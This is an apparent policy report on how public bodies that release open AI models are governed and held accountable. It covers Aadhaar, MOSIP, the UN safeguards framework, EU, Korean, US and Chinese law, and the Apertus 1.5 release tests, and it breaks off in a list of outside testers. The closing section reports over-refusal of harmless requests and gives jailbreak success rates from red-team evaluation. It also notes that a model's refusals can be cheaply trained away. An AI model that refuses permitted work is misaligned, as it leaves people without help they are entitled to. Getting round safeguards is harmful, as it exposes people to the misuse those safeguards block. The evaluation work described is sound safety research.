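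Opponents led by a retired judge, K.S. Puttaswamy, had already gone to the Supreme Court. They argued that the system invaded people's privacy and cut poor people off from benefits. In 2013 the court ordered that nobody should suffer for lacking a number, but government departments kept demanding one. In its final judgment, in September 2018, the court voted four to one to uphold Aadhaar for welfare payments and income tax. It struck down the rules that made people link it to bank accounts and phone numbers, and ended private companies' right to use it based on a contract alone. It also cut the time UIDAI could keep authentication records from five years to six months. The dissenting judge, D.Y. Chandrachud, would have struck down the whole Act because the government had passed it as a money bill, which the upper house can't block.

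Within days of the court's ruling, UIDAI told phone companies to submit plans for ending their use of Aadhaar checks. It could enforce this because the checks went through its own servers. In 2019 Parliament passed an amendment that let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again if the customer agreed, and rules issued in January 2025 allowed more private companies to apply for access. The 2019 amendment also responded to the court's complaint that only UIDAI could start a prosecution under the Act. Individuals can now do so for some offences, and organisations that misuse the system face civil fines of up to 10 million rupees.

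India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examined UIDAI's work from 2014 to 2019 in a report that reached Parliament in 2022. By late 2019 UIDAI had cancelled more than 475,000 ID numbers as duplicates, although it collected biometrics to ensure that each person had only one. It had no system for analysing why authentication failed, and it had not made sure that other organisations' authentication devices and applications couldn't store personal data. People had to pay to have their fingerprints retaken even when an enrolment operator had captured them badly. UIDAI answered that its matching was about 99.9 percent accurate and that the difficulties came mainly from people with poor-quality biometrics. That may be true, but 0.1 percent of a billion people is a million, and people with worn fingerprints are often manual labourers who depend on rations.

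People can complain to UIDAI through a telephone helpline, online or at a regional office. The auditor found that complaints made at regional offices didn't reach headquarters in a form that anyone could analyse, so UIDAI had no clear picture of what was going wrong. In January 2018 a reporter for *The Tribune*, an Indian newspaper, paid 500 rupees for a login that displayed the name and address behind any Aadhaar number. UIDAI said someone had misused a search tool meant for officials who handle complaints, and that no biometric data had leaked. It also filed a police complaint that named the reporter, which could discourage others from reporting security flaws. Within a week it announced a temporary number that people can give out instead of their Aadhaar number, a repair that only a central operator could offer.

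The most serious criticism is that people are refused food when their fingerprints don't match. In 2018 UIDAI's chief executive told the Supreme Court that about 12 percent of authentication attempts for government services failed. UIDAI replied to critics that a failed match doesn't mean a refusal. The Act requires agencies to offer people without a number another form of identification, and in October 2017 UIDAI had told agencies to serve people whose fingerprints didn't match and to record the exception. When the rating agency Moody's wrote in 2023 that the system often led to denials of service, the government replied that Moody's had cited no evidence and that people could use an iris scan, face recognition or a code sent to their phone.

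In a large randomised trial in the state of Jharkhand, the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found that requiring fingerprints at ration shops did not, on its own, reduce theft from the ration programme. It cut benefits by about 10 percent for households that had not previously linked an Aadhaar number, so an instruction to make exceptions did not ensure that people got their food. The state governments ran the programme and UIDAI ran the database, so each could blame the other when a shopkeeper turned someone away.

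On paper, Aadhaar meets all four conditions. It has a named authority with full technical control, funding from the national budget, and a court that can overrule it. The auditor can only make recommendations, but it makes them publicly. Even so, the court took six years to reach its final judgment, and UIDAI didn't collect the data needed to show how often it was failing people. A body that meets the four conditions is able to carry a duty, but how well it does so depends partly on whether anyone measures its failures.

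### MOSIP and the split between authors and operators

Governments that want a national identity system can now start with free software. A team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore began writing MOSIP, the Modular Open Source Identity Platform, in 2018 with money from foundations including the Gates Foundation and Tata Trusts. *How the DPG Standard and the Universal DPI Safeguards Framework are charting a common course* (Taneja, Stabilito and Illavarasan, 2026) reports that more than ten countries have implemented it. The Philippines, Morocco and Ethiopia are among them.

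The Bangalore team writes, releases and fixes the code, but it doesn't enrol anyone or hold any country's data. In the Philippines, a 2018 law makes the national statistics office responsible for the identity system, and a separate privacy commission supervises how it handles personal data. The central bank took on printing the cards and, after long delays, ended its contract with the manufacturer in 2024. Filipinos still waiting for a card could complain to their own government, but the programmers in Bangalore could have done nothing about the delays.

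If the flaw is in the shared code, the MOSIP team can publish a correction, but each country has to test and install it, as with the software that X-Road's joint institute maintains. Many countries have changed MOSIP to fit their own laws and older databases, which slows updates. The open-source licence disclaims any warranty, so a government harmed by a bug is unlikely to recover its losses from the developers.

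Each MOSIP operator has a national budget and answers to national courts, while the Bangalore team that develops the software depends largely on donors and answers to no comparable authority. This works tolerably because there are only about a dozen operators and the team knows all of them. If it discovers a serious flaw, it can telephone every agency that needs the fix. The developers of an open model have the same limited role, but they don't know most of the people running their model. A state could recreate part of the MOSIP arrangement by naming an agency to run the official copy of the model and giving that agency the duties of an operator.

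### The Universal DPI Safeguards Framework

UIDAI and the Estonian agencies had to work out many of their safeguards while their systems were running. The United Nations has since tried to provide general guidelines for designing and operating digital public infrastructure in *The Universal DPI Safeguards Framework*. Its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and the UN Development Programme lead the work. The first version came out in 2024 after consultations that included a working group of 44 members.

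The framework has 18 principles. Half are foundational, such as doing no harm, excluding nobody and providing an effective remedy. The other half are operational, such as data security and long-term funding. About 300 recommendations for "responsible authorities" fall under these principles, arranged by the stages of a system's life, from the first plans to daily operation. For example, before a government enrols anyone in a new identity system, it would use the recommendations to decide who should hear complaints. The risks fall into three groups: exclusion, threats to safety, and structural weaknesses in how a country governs the system.

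The UN team revised the framework in 2025. Taneja and colleagues, who work for the UN and the Digital Public Goods Alliance, say the revision drew on advice about financial inclusion, children's rights, cybersecurity and the use of AI in public infrastructure. In September 2025 the UN team and a partner campaign announced an Accelerator, which offers governments training, templates and technical help to put the recommendations into practice.

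A further revision is under way. CADE's *Applications open for 2026–2027 DPI Safeguards Working Groups* describes a programme scheduled to run from November 2026 to September 2027. One working group is for officials working on finance, planning, technology and national infrastructure programmes, and the other is for technical experts and advisers from civil society, philanthropy and development organisations. The groups will cover financing, public financial management, governance and technical standards, and contribute to a practical guide and to version 3.0 of the framework. The emphasis on finance is sensible, since many of the 300 recommendations require staff whose salaries need funding every year.

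The framework does not bind governments. It has no inspectors or penalties, and a ministry can adopt the easy recommendations and ignore the rest. The recommendations become binding only if another institution enforces them, for instance if a parliament writes some of them into law or a development bank makes a loan conditional on them. Measured against the four conditions, the framework describes what a responsible body should do and offers some technical help, but it provides neither permanent funding nor an authority with the power to compel. Much of it also assumes that the infrastructure has an operator. If a ministry published a model and then disbanded the team, nobody would be left to carry out the recommendations on monitoring and redress.

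### What the Digital Public Goods Standard demands of AI

The Digital Public Goods Standard applies to the product. Developers apply for a listing by showing that they meet nine indicators, which cover the licence, documentation, privacy, avoidance of harm and similar matters. For AI systems, the Digital Public Goods Alliance has added requirements beyond the publication of data, code and weights. Taneja and colleagues list several:

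- Developers must explain where the training data came from, how they collected and processed it, and what biases or gaps they know about.
- They must assess possible harm, especially to vulnerable groups, and show that they tested the system on different populations and in different situations.
- They must provide ways to interpret the system's outputs, and guidance on which uses are appropriate, which are not and where it is likely to perform badly.
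- They need a process for monitoring the system, receiving users' feedback, reviewing problems and updating the model.

All listed products also need policies for dealing with illegal content such as child abuse material. Under recently tightened privacy rules, applicants must show, for example, that they collect only the data they need and control who can see it. An annex recommends, but does not require, further measures such as data protection officers, independent ethics reviews and continuous logging.

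The requirements address all three safety duties, though unevenly. The tests they describe mostly assess whether a system treats people fairly and works for those it serves. Developers must consider possible misuse, but Taneja and colleagues mention no specific test for whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and no test result that would rule out publication. Developers could honestly document a model's dangers and still get it listed. As a misuse control, usage guidance helps well-meaning users avoid mistakes and gives a ministry terms to include in its contracts, but it won't deter a criminal.

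The requirement for monitoring and updates comes closest to incident response. How well it works depends on the developer's money and staff, because the Alliance doesn't pay for upkeep. It binds only developers who want the listing. A government could strengthen it by buying only listed systems. A developer who stopped handling complaints would then lose public-sector customers as well as its place in the registry, provided the Alliance noticed during its yearly review.

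### Powers that need a running system

Estonia was able to suspend ID cards and close its key directory because cardholders depended on online services. India's UIDAI was able to cut off the phone companies and introduce temporary ID numbers for the same reason. A public body that hosts an AI model has equivalent powers over the model it hosts, but not over downloaded copies.

Other measures don't require control over the copies. The law could require a Swiss or Korean institution to announce flaws within a fixed time, even if nobody has exploited them. The institution could run a complaints office and submit to an auditor, and a court could order it to correct a misleading safety report or stop distributing a version. A grant agreement could require repayment if the developers skipped promised tests, although Estonia's settlement with Gemalto suggests that the state shouldn't expect to get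 much back.

Certificate checking could be adapted for organisations that want others to trust their use of a model. The developer would publish a signed list of withdrawn versions, and a hospital or ministry would require its contractors to check the list before each use. A contractor running a withdrawn version would breach its contract. Somebody would have to keep the list current for years, but this would cost far less than running a model for the public. The scheme would cover only the organisations that agreed to check the list.

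Central control also creates a privacy risk, which the Indian judges recognised when they shortened the time authentication records could be kept. A server that checks every transaction can also record who made it and when. An agency that logs requests to a public chatbot to catch misuse will collect material far more revealing than a record of fingerprint checks, including people's medical questions and legal troubles. The agency would need a firm limit on how long it keeps those logs, and an outside regulator to enforce that limit.

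## Legal texts: what the law asks of a public body that releases a model

In the European Union, anyone who publishes a general-purpose AI model, including a public authority, already has binding duties and an outside regulator. The AI Act has taken effect in stages since 2024, and the Digital Omnibus on AI amended parts of it in July 2026. The Act's strict safety duties apply only to the largest models, and hardly any state-backed open model is large enough. For the rest, the Act requires little more than a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

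### Who counts as the provider

The duties fall on a model's "provider". The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the current definition. A provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. EPFL and ETH Zurich qualify as developers. A ministry would also qualify if it hired a contractor to train a model and published it under the ministry's name. A ministry that only hands out grants, as South Korea's did for A.X K1, is not a provider, and neither is a supercomputing centre that lends its machines. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider in a consortium such as OpenEuroLLM will usually be the coordinator, but that depends on the case.

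Switzerland isn't in the EU, but the Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines lists offering a download as one way of placing a model on the market. People in the EU can download Apertus from Hugging Face, so the Swiss universities have to follow EU law if they want to keep offering it to them.

The Act excludes models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research, but a university would struggle to claim this exclusion for Apertus. The Apertus 1.5 technical report, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), describes the model as a foundation for products and services, and the licence lets any company use it. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Until then, a developer's only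 duty under the Act is to give early notice if the model is among the very largest.

A model is on the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they charge for it. A public university that gives its weights away and sells nothing could therefore make a better argument, that it has no commercial activity. But EU product law has long treated some supply by non-profit bodies as commercial, and the Commission's FAQ mentions no exception for public or charitable developers. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the question. The Swiss team hasn't made this argument. With the first Apertus release, it published transparency documents that followed the EU's template.

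### What an open licence removes

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties that all providers of general-purpose models start with. They must keep technical documentation that regulators can request, including their test methods and results. They must give useful information to companies that build on the model. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a reasonably detailed summary of the training data.

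The two documentation duties do not apply if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use it. According to the Commission's FAQ, the developer must also not charge for the model. A developer outside the EU that meets these conditions also need not appoint a representative there. These developers must still have a copyright policy and a training summary, and they still have a general duty to cooperate with regulators.

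This exemption changes little for Apertus, whose developers publish far more than the documentation rules require, but it matters more for a team that releases only weights. For an ordinary model, the Act addresses evaluation only in its technical documentation rules, which require the provider to record what testing it did. Openly licensed models are exempt from that requirement, so a ministry could publish a 30-billion-parameter model without running any safety tests and still comply with the Act's rules on models.

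The Commission justifies the relief on the grounds that open models are transparent. That transparency lets outsiders test published weights themselves, but they can't work out from the weights which dangers the developer looked for or what it found before release. A rule that kept only the duty to record test results would have been a very small burden on open developers.

To qualify for the relief, a model's licence must let people use, modify and distribute it freely. Some state-backed models come with a ban on commercial use, which doesn't meet this condition, so their developers would have to provide the full documentation if they offer the model in the EU. Bans on harmful uses, like those in BLOOM's licence, raise the question of whether they also fail the condition. That case is more awkward because the developer adopted the restrictions as a safety measure.

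Providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extra time applies to BLOOM and the early Falcon models but not to Apertus, which came out in September 2025.

### Working out training compute

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication. Developers usually estimate the total with a simple formula:

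operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads. The 6 is there because, for each token in training, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program calculates how to correct that parameter.

The first Apertus 70B model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. For version 1.5, the team trained the same model on another 2 trillion tokens, adding about 8.4 × 10^23 operations. The table uses the figures Xu and colleagues report and leaves out post-training.

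| Model | Tokens in total | Estimated operations | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0, 8 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion parameters | 19 trillion | 9.1 × 10^23 | 9% |
| Apertus 1.0, 70 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion parameters | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | 71% |

The larger model is not far below the systemic-risk threshold, and training it on another 6.8 trillion tokens would take it over. The presumption counts cumulative training, so each improved version of a model moves closer to the threshold unless the team starts again from scratch, which resets the count to zero. A public developer that keeps improving its model could therefore take on new legal duties, and should budget for them.

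Most state-backed models are smaller and so further from 10^25. Even a 70-billion-parameter model would need nearly 24 trillion training tokens to reach it. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, but the formula counts only the 33 billion or so that it uses for any one token, so it would need about 50 trillion tokens.

The Commission treats 10^23 training operations as a rough minimum for calling a model "general-purpose". A national model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, takes 8.4 × 10^22, so its developers might have no duties, even on copyright. The Commission can still decide that a smaller model is general enough to count.

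Many governments adapt somebody else's base model instead of training one from scratch. Under the Commission's guidelines, a team that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the first Apertus 70B, that would mean training on about 5 trillion more tokens. Version 1.5's continued pretraining was 13 percent of the original, so another country's institute would have had no provider duties if it had done the same work. Teaching a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of that. The one-third rule protects thousands of small developers from paperwork they couldn't manage, but a person who removes a model's safeguards and republishes it also doesn't become a provider by doing so.

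Compute is an imperfect guide to danger. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers increasingly improve models through more efficient algorithms and designs, without a matching rise in computing power. A model trained with 7 × 10^24 operations in 2026 can probably do more than one trained with the same amount in 2023. To account for this, the Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology changes. It also lets the Commission place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk category if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. State-backed models are far enough behind the leaders that the Commission has little reason to use that power on them soon.

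### Systemic-risk duties and open weights

Open models above the threshold get no exemption. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Unless the provider persuades the Commission that the model isn't dangerous despite its size, it must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce risks at the European level. It must also track and report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

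These rules come close to the three safety duties, and a developer can do much of the evaluation before publishing. The duties to secure the model and reduce its risks fit open weights less well. Security matters mainly before release and for versions that the developer keeps back, because anyone can download the released weights. The duty to reduce risks continues after release, when the provider has lost most of its tools for doing so.

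For incident reporting, the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition covers only harm that has already happened, which leaves the same gap that Estonia's identity cards exposed. If researchers discovered that a published model could guide someone through making a nerve agent, that discovery alone would not be a serious incident. The provider of a systemic-risk model would still have to address it under the duty to assess and reduce risks, which does not apply to providers of smaller models.

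A provider can show that it complies by following the Commission-backed Code of Practice or by another adequate route. Following the code isn't conclusive proof. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes such codes as having limited legal effect, and the Commission can still check whether a provider that signed the code actually complies.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

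The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It did not change the four basic duties for models or the relief from them for open-source models. Most of its changes concern AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a chatbot or a program that scores benefit claims.

The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules for uses such as recruitment and access to public benefits will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. A government office that uses an open model for benefit claims therefore has about a year before most of these rules apply to it.

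The Omnibus also bans systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The Act normally exempts open-source systems from most of its rules, but not from its bans.

This is the Act's most direct attempt to control misuse of open releases. Its preamble lists acceptable measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filters that only an operator can run. Providers are to allow for people getting round those measures "without significant technical modification", which suggests that a developer isn't at fault when someone retrains the model to remove its safeguards. A provider that learns of misuse must respond, but what counts as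 a reasonable response depends on how it released the system, and the preamble gives open-source releases as the example. Apertus is largely unaffected, since version 1.5 can read images but answers only in text.

### Enforcement against public bodies

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office, and has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require a provider to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal means stopping further supply, which a university could do quickly by deleting its download page. Recall means getting copies back or disabling them. The Commission could order a recall, but the university couldn't carry it out and could at most write to the people who had the model. Xu and colleagues report that people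 must accept a usage policy before downloading Apertus 1.5, and that the team can use this gated download to send updates to those who deploy the model. This would help the team send a recall notice, but the notice wouldn't reach people who got their copies from others.

Fines for model providers can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for breaking the Act's rules deliberately or through negligence, withholding or falsifying information, ignoring a required measure, or refusing access for an evaluation. It contains no exception for public bodies. A university with less than €500 million in turnover would face the €15 million ceiling, though it isn't clear what "turnover" means for an institution funded mainly by public money. Any fine has to be proportionate, so a public developer that forgot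 a training summary would pay far less than the maximum.

The rules for AI systems, by contrast, let each member state decide how far regulators may fine its own public authorities, under a separate article reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. *Article 100*, on the same site, lets the European Data Protection Supervisor fine EU institutions, and the law firm CMS gives the maximum fine for their use of banned practices as €1.5 million. The member states' discretion over fines belongs to the article on systems, and CMS reads the article on model providers as independent of it, so this discretion is not a general shield for public bodies.

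A public body that builds a chatbot on its own model would answer to the AI Office for both. The Omnibus made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose developer also made the model, and gave it powers to inspect premises, copy records and impose daily penalties. If a separate organisation runs the chatbot, as the Public AI Inference Utility does with Apertus, national regulators would normally supervise that organisation.

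Fining a public developer takes money from the budget that pays for testing and repairs, so an order to publish a missing document or take down a version would usually do more good. A fine on a Swiss university would also be hard to collect, because the EU has no authority in Switzerland and the open-source relief removes the need for a representative in the EU. The Commission's real leverage is its power to restrict the model's access to the European market, which the Swiss developers presumably care about.

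The regulator also needs staff who understand the models. In the Omnibus, the EU's legislators called on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent technical experts, but left the amount to the budget process. The Commission's enforcement powers over models are four months old. A duty in a statute also isn't evidence that anyone performs it, and families in India lost rations despite the Aadhaar Act. One therefore has to look at public developers' tests to learn whether they test their models well.

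### The Cyber Resilience Act

A different EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers security flaws. It requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to build their products securely, fix vulnerabilities and supply updates. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the Act's other rules start on 11 December 2027.

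Lawmakers worried that these duties would crush open-source projects, so the law doesn't count developers as manufacturers if they publish free software without making money from it. It also created a category with lighter duties, the "open-source software steward", for organisations that provide long-term support for free software intended for commercial use. A steward is typically a foundation that looks after a widely used library. Regulators can't fine a steward, but it must have a written cybersecurity policy, help developers handle vulnerabilities and cooperate with regulators. It must also report exploited flaws and serious security incidents to the extent that it is involved in development or runs the project's systems.

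A university that looked after an open model for years would resemble a steward, but it is doubtful that this category covers the model's weights, because the law defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers that a program reads. The law clearly covers the program, so it would apply if attackers exploited a flaw in llama.cpp's file-reading code. A company that sells a product containing an open model must also make sure that the components it uses don't undermine the product's security, which gives it a reason to ask the model's developers questions.

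Even if a court decided that weights are software, the Cyber Resilience Act would cover only part of the problem. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A weakness that lets someone trick a hospital's chatbot into revealing patient records fits that definition. But nothing in the Act would require a report when someone asks a model on their own laptop how to culture a pathogen, because that person isn't attacking the model.

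The steward's role is still a useful pattern. It suits a body that sustains a project without controlling its users, and it imposes duties that such a body can meet. A similar category for open models, with a duty to report newly discovered dangerous abilities, would fill the gap that the AI Act leaves below its systemic-risk threshold.

### Liability for defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets a person claim compensation from a manufacturer for death, injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, and courts can presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive names software, including AI systems, as a product for the first time.

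The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion would probably apply to a university that gives its model away, for much the same reasons the university might give for being outside the AI Act. The directive does not apply to the current Apertus releases in any case, because they came out too early.

Liability then passes to whoever sells something built on the model. If a company puts Apertus into a medical advice app and the app tells a patient to take a lethal dose, the patient's family can sue the company, even if the fault was already in the weights. Having received the model for free is no defence. Anyone who substantially changes a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. A business that sells a modified model with its safeguards removed could therefore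 be liable even if the AI Act's one-third rule would exempt it.

This arrangement gives companies a good reason to test open models before using them, but it gives the public developer no such reason. It also offers very little to victims of deliberate crime. If a fraudster used a downloaded model to write convincing letters to pensioners, the pensioners would have to show that the model itself was defective, and even then the directive wouldn't compensate them for the money they lost. A separate AI liability directive would have made some negligence claims easier, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

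### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It covers companies, other organisations and state bodies that do business with AI. They must label AI-generated material and take extra care with "high-impact" uses, such as medical devices and loan decisions. Developers of very large models must also identify and reduce risks throughout each model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

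The government set the threshold for those safety duties at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. A.X K1, the largest open model the Korean state has backed, would need to be trained on about 500 trillion tokens to reach it. Korea's AI law therefore imposes no duty to manage catastrophic risks from the model. Fines under the law are capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

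The ministry has much more power over SK Telecom through its grant. It could make testing for dangerous abilities a condition of the next payment without parliament's approval. The ministry both enforces the Act and funds the models, which saves time but means it must check projects whose success it has promised to the public.

### American and Chinese rules on open weights

Governments that adapt a foreign base model depend on decisions made in the countries that produce the leading models. American policy on open weights is unclear. In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the rule, criticises its broad exclusion for published weights, which meant the rule didn't cover most open development. Chris McGuire told the technology podcast ChinaTalk that the Trump administration isn't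 enforcing the rule.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts how the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June saying it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. It could do this because the models ran on computers it controlled. If the same letter had gone to a developer that had published its weights a week earlier, the developer could have taken down only its own page.

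A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government test top models before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, and it is still unclear how it treats open weights. Requiring a license to publish open weights would go further and could be challenged in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether the US Constitution protects weights as speech, and recommends building speech protections into any licensing scheme.

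In a draft published on 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export catalogue, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Of the 40, 23 are AI technologies. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the list also covers chip design and large computing clusters.

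China's draft controls on AI exports make some allowances for open models. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would not apply to technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and new exports of open-source technology could get simplified licensing. The draft covers installing a model that contains restricted technology on computers abroad, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The commerce ministry gave misuse as one of its reasons, including AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself.

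Public comment closed on 15 November. If the final rules resemble the draft, a city or ministry that has already built on Alibaba's Qwen could keep using its copy. The next version might be delayed, or might not arrive at all if Chinese officials withheld a licence. A government with its own fully open model would be less exposed, because it could continue training from its own data and code.

### Where export controls can still act

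Export law controls transfers from one person to another. Publishing a model transfers it to everybody, which leaves officials no later shipment to stop. Khawam argues that controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points.

A government's clearest opportunity to control a model is before publication, while the weights are still on the developer's computers. It can require an export licence, then refuse it or attach conditions. For an open model, a licence requirement is very close to a ban. Just Security warns that developers would have to check who their users are, which defeats the purpose of open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse at home. A state that backs its own model doesn't need export law to control its release, because it can withhold consent as the funder or owner.

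Governments can also control the chips and rented computing power that large models need. A model as large as Kimi K3 won't run on a home computer, so a group that wants to use or retrain it has to get suitable hardware, and a cloud company can question customers before renting to them. A state can also restrict technical help, for example by stopping its engineers from adapting a public model for a foreign weapons programme. It can restrict access to better, unpublished versions too.

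None of this does much to control a small model. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus runs on a good laptop, and anyone with the file can use it without foreign chips, a cloud account or an engineer. Many state-backed models are about that size. The last point at which the law can reliably prevent a dangerous release of such a model is the public body's decision to publish it.

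## Release records: what state-backed teams tested before publication

The EU's AI Act doesn't require safety tests for most models of ordinary size, so public bodies usually decide for themselves what to test before publishing one. One of the most detailed accounts of such testing comes from the Swiss team behind Apertus, which released version 1.5 on 24 July 2026. The release announcement from CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre that leads the project with EPFL and ETH Zurich, listed new features and existing users but didn't mention safety tests. The team published its full account in a technical report in October, more than two months after the weights became public.

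### Safety training in Apertus 1.5

Xu and colleagues distinguish safety tests from performance tests. A team comparing models on mathematics mostly cares about average scores, but a team deciding whether to publish a model needs to know the worst thing the model could plausibly help someone do, because a single likely and serious harm is reason enough to hold it back. The Swiss team also assumes that people will remove the refusals from any model it publishes, so it looked separately at how the model treats ordinary users and what it could do for a malicious user once the refusals were gone.

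The Apertus models' safety training is meant for ordinary users. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers, about 16,000 of the 3.7 million examples (0.4 percent) taught refusal. Most of the safety behaviour comes from later training, in which the model learns to favour better answers over worse ones. One stage of that training uses the Apertus charter, a published set of principles for how the models should behave.

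The team put only the 8-billion-parameter model through the charter stage and released the more capable 70-billion-parameter model without it. The larger model still scored higher on the team's own measure of how well answers follow the charter, 72.2 percent against 66.7 percent, so skipping the stage probably did little damage.

### Standard tests

The team next ran published safety tests. It used three of them (for social bias, recognition of hateful text and hazardous knowledge) to guide training and held out the rest. The held-out tests give better evidence because the developers could not tune the model to them.

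HarmBench, one of the tests kept back, is a collection of harmful requests. The team used both plain requests and jailbreaks, which are human-written prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. The score is the share of attempts that succeed, so lower is better. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 26.5 percent, down from its predecessor's 35.2 percent, and the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 29.1 percent, down from 31.9 percent.

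The smaller Apertus model complied with only 1.3 percent of harmful requests made plainly, but with 31.5 percent of those that used a known jailbreak. Its average is close to the jailbreak figure because, judging by the three percentages, the test set contains about five jailbreaks for every plain request.

Other open models show that stronger refusals are possible. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (9 billion parameters) scored 1.6 percent on the same test, and the fully open OLMo 3 (7 billion) scored 21 percent. Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion) scored 39.2 percent, worse than either Apertus model.

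Results on hazardous knowledge are harder to interpret. WMDP is a multiple-choice quiz that tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that could be useful for attacks. With four options per question, guessing would score 25 percent. The 8-billion model got 53.5 percent right and the 70-billion model 56.7 percent, each about two points more than its predecessor. The team didn't try to lower these scores, because much of the same knowledge supports ordinary scientific ability. Xu and colleagues don't name a score that would have stopped the release. The quiz also can't show whether a model could guide someone through a real procedure.

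The results for toxic text were mixed. Both models became better at recognising hateful statements, and the larger one improved a lot on social bias. But when testers had the models continue texts in various languages, the share of toxic continuations rose from 4.7 to 7.9 percent for the smaller model and from 3.7 to 7.0 percent for the larger. These rates are close to those of OLMo and Llama. Attackers can also use images against version 1.5. Image-based attacks succeeded 38 percent of the time against the smaller model and 28.5 percent against the larger, compared with 18 percent for Google's Gemma 4 and 52.1 percent for the European model EuroVLM.

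OR-Bench measures the opposite fault, refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The smaller model refused 3.6 percent of the prompts in the hard part of this test after supervised fine-tuning, and 81.5 percent at release. For the larger model, the figure rose from 2.9 to 67.6 percent. Most of the increase came when the team trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers.

Xu and colleagues present these figures as a trend, not as an error rate, because some of the hard OR-Bench prompts deserve a refusal. Still, the OR-Bench and HarmBench results together suggest that the model responds more to alarming words than to actual danger. It may refuse to tell a novelist how a poison works, yet it often complies with harmful requests from a practised attacker. Excessive refusals can also undermine safety by giving people with legitimate questions a reason to download a modified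 copy that refuses nothing.

### Manual review and outside testers

After the standard tests, the Swiss team questions every release candidate by hand, and this review can block publication. The reviewers work in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian because it has relatively little training text and a different alphabet. For risks from malicious users, they also test a copy of the model with its refusals removed. They hold long conversations with the normal version, pretending to have an innocent interest in the subject. The project's safety and security lead then recommends whether to release the model.

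Three outside organisations had early access to the candidates, including the copies without refusals:

- Spiez Lab, part of the Federal Office for Civil Protection, was to examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives.
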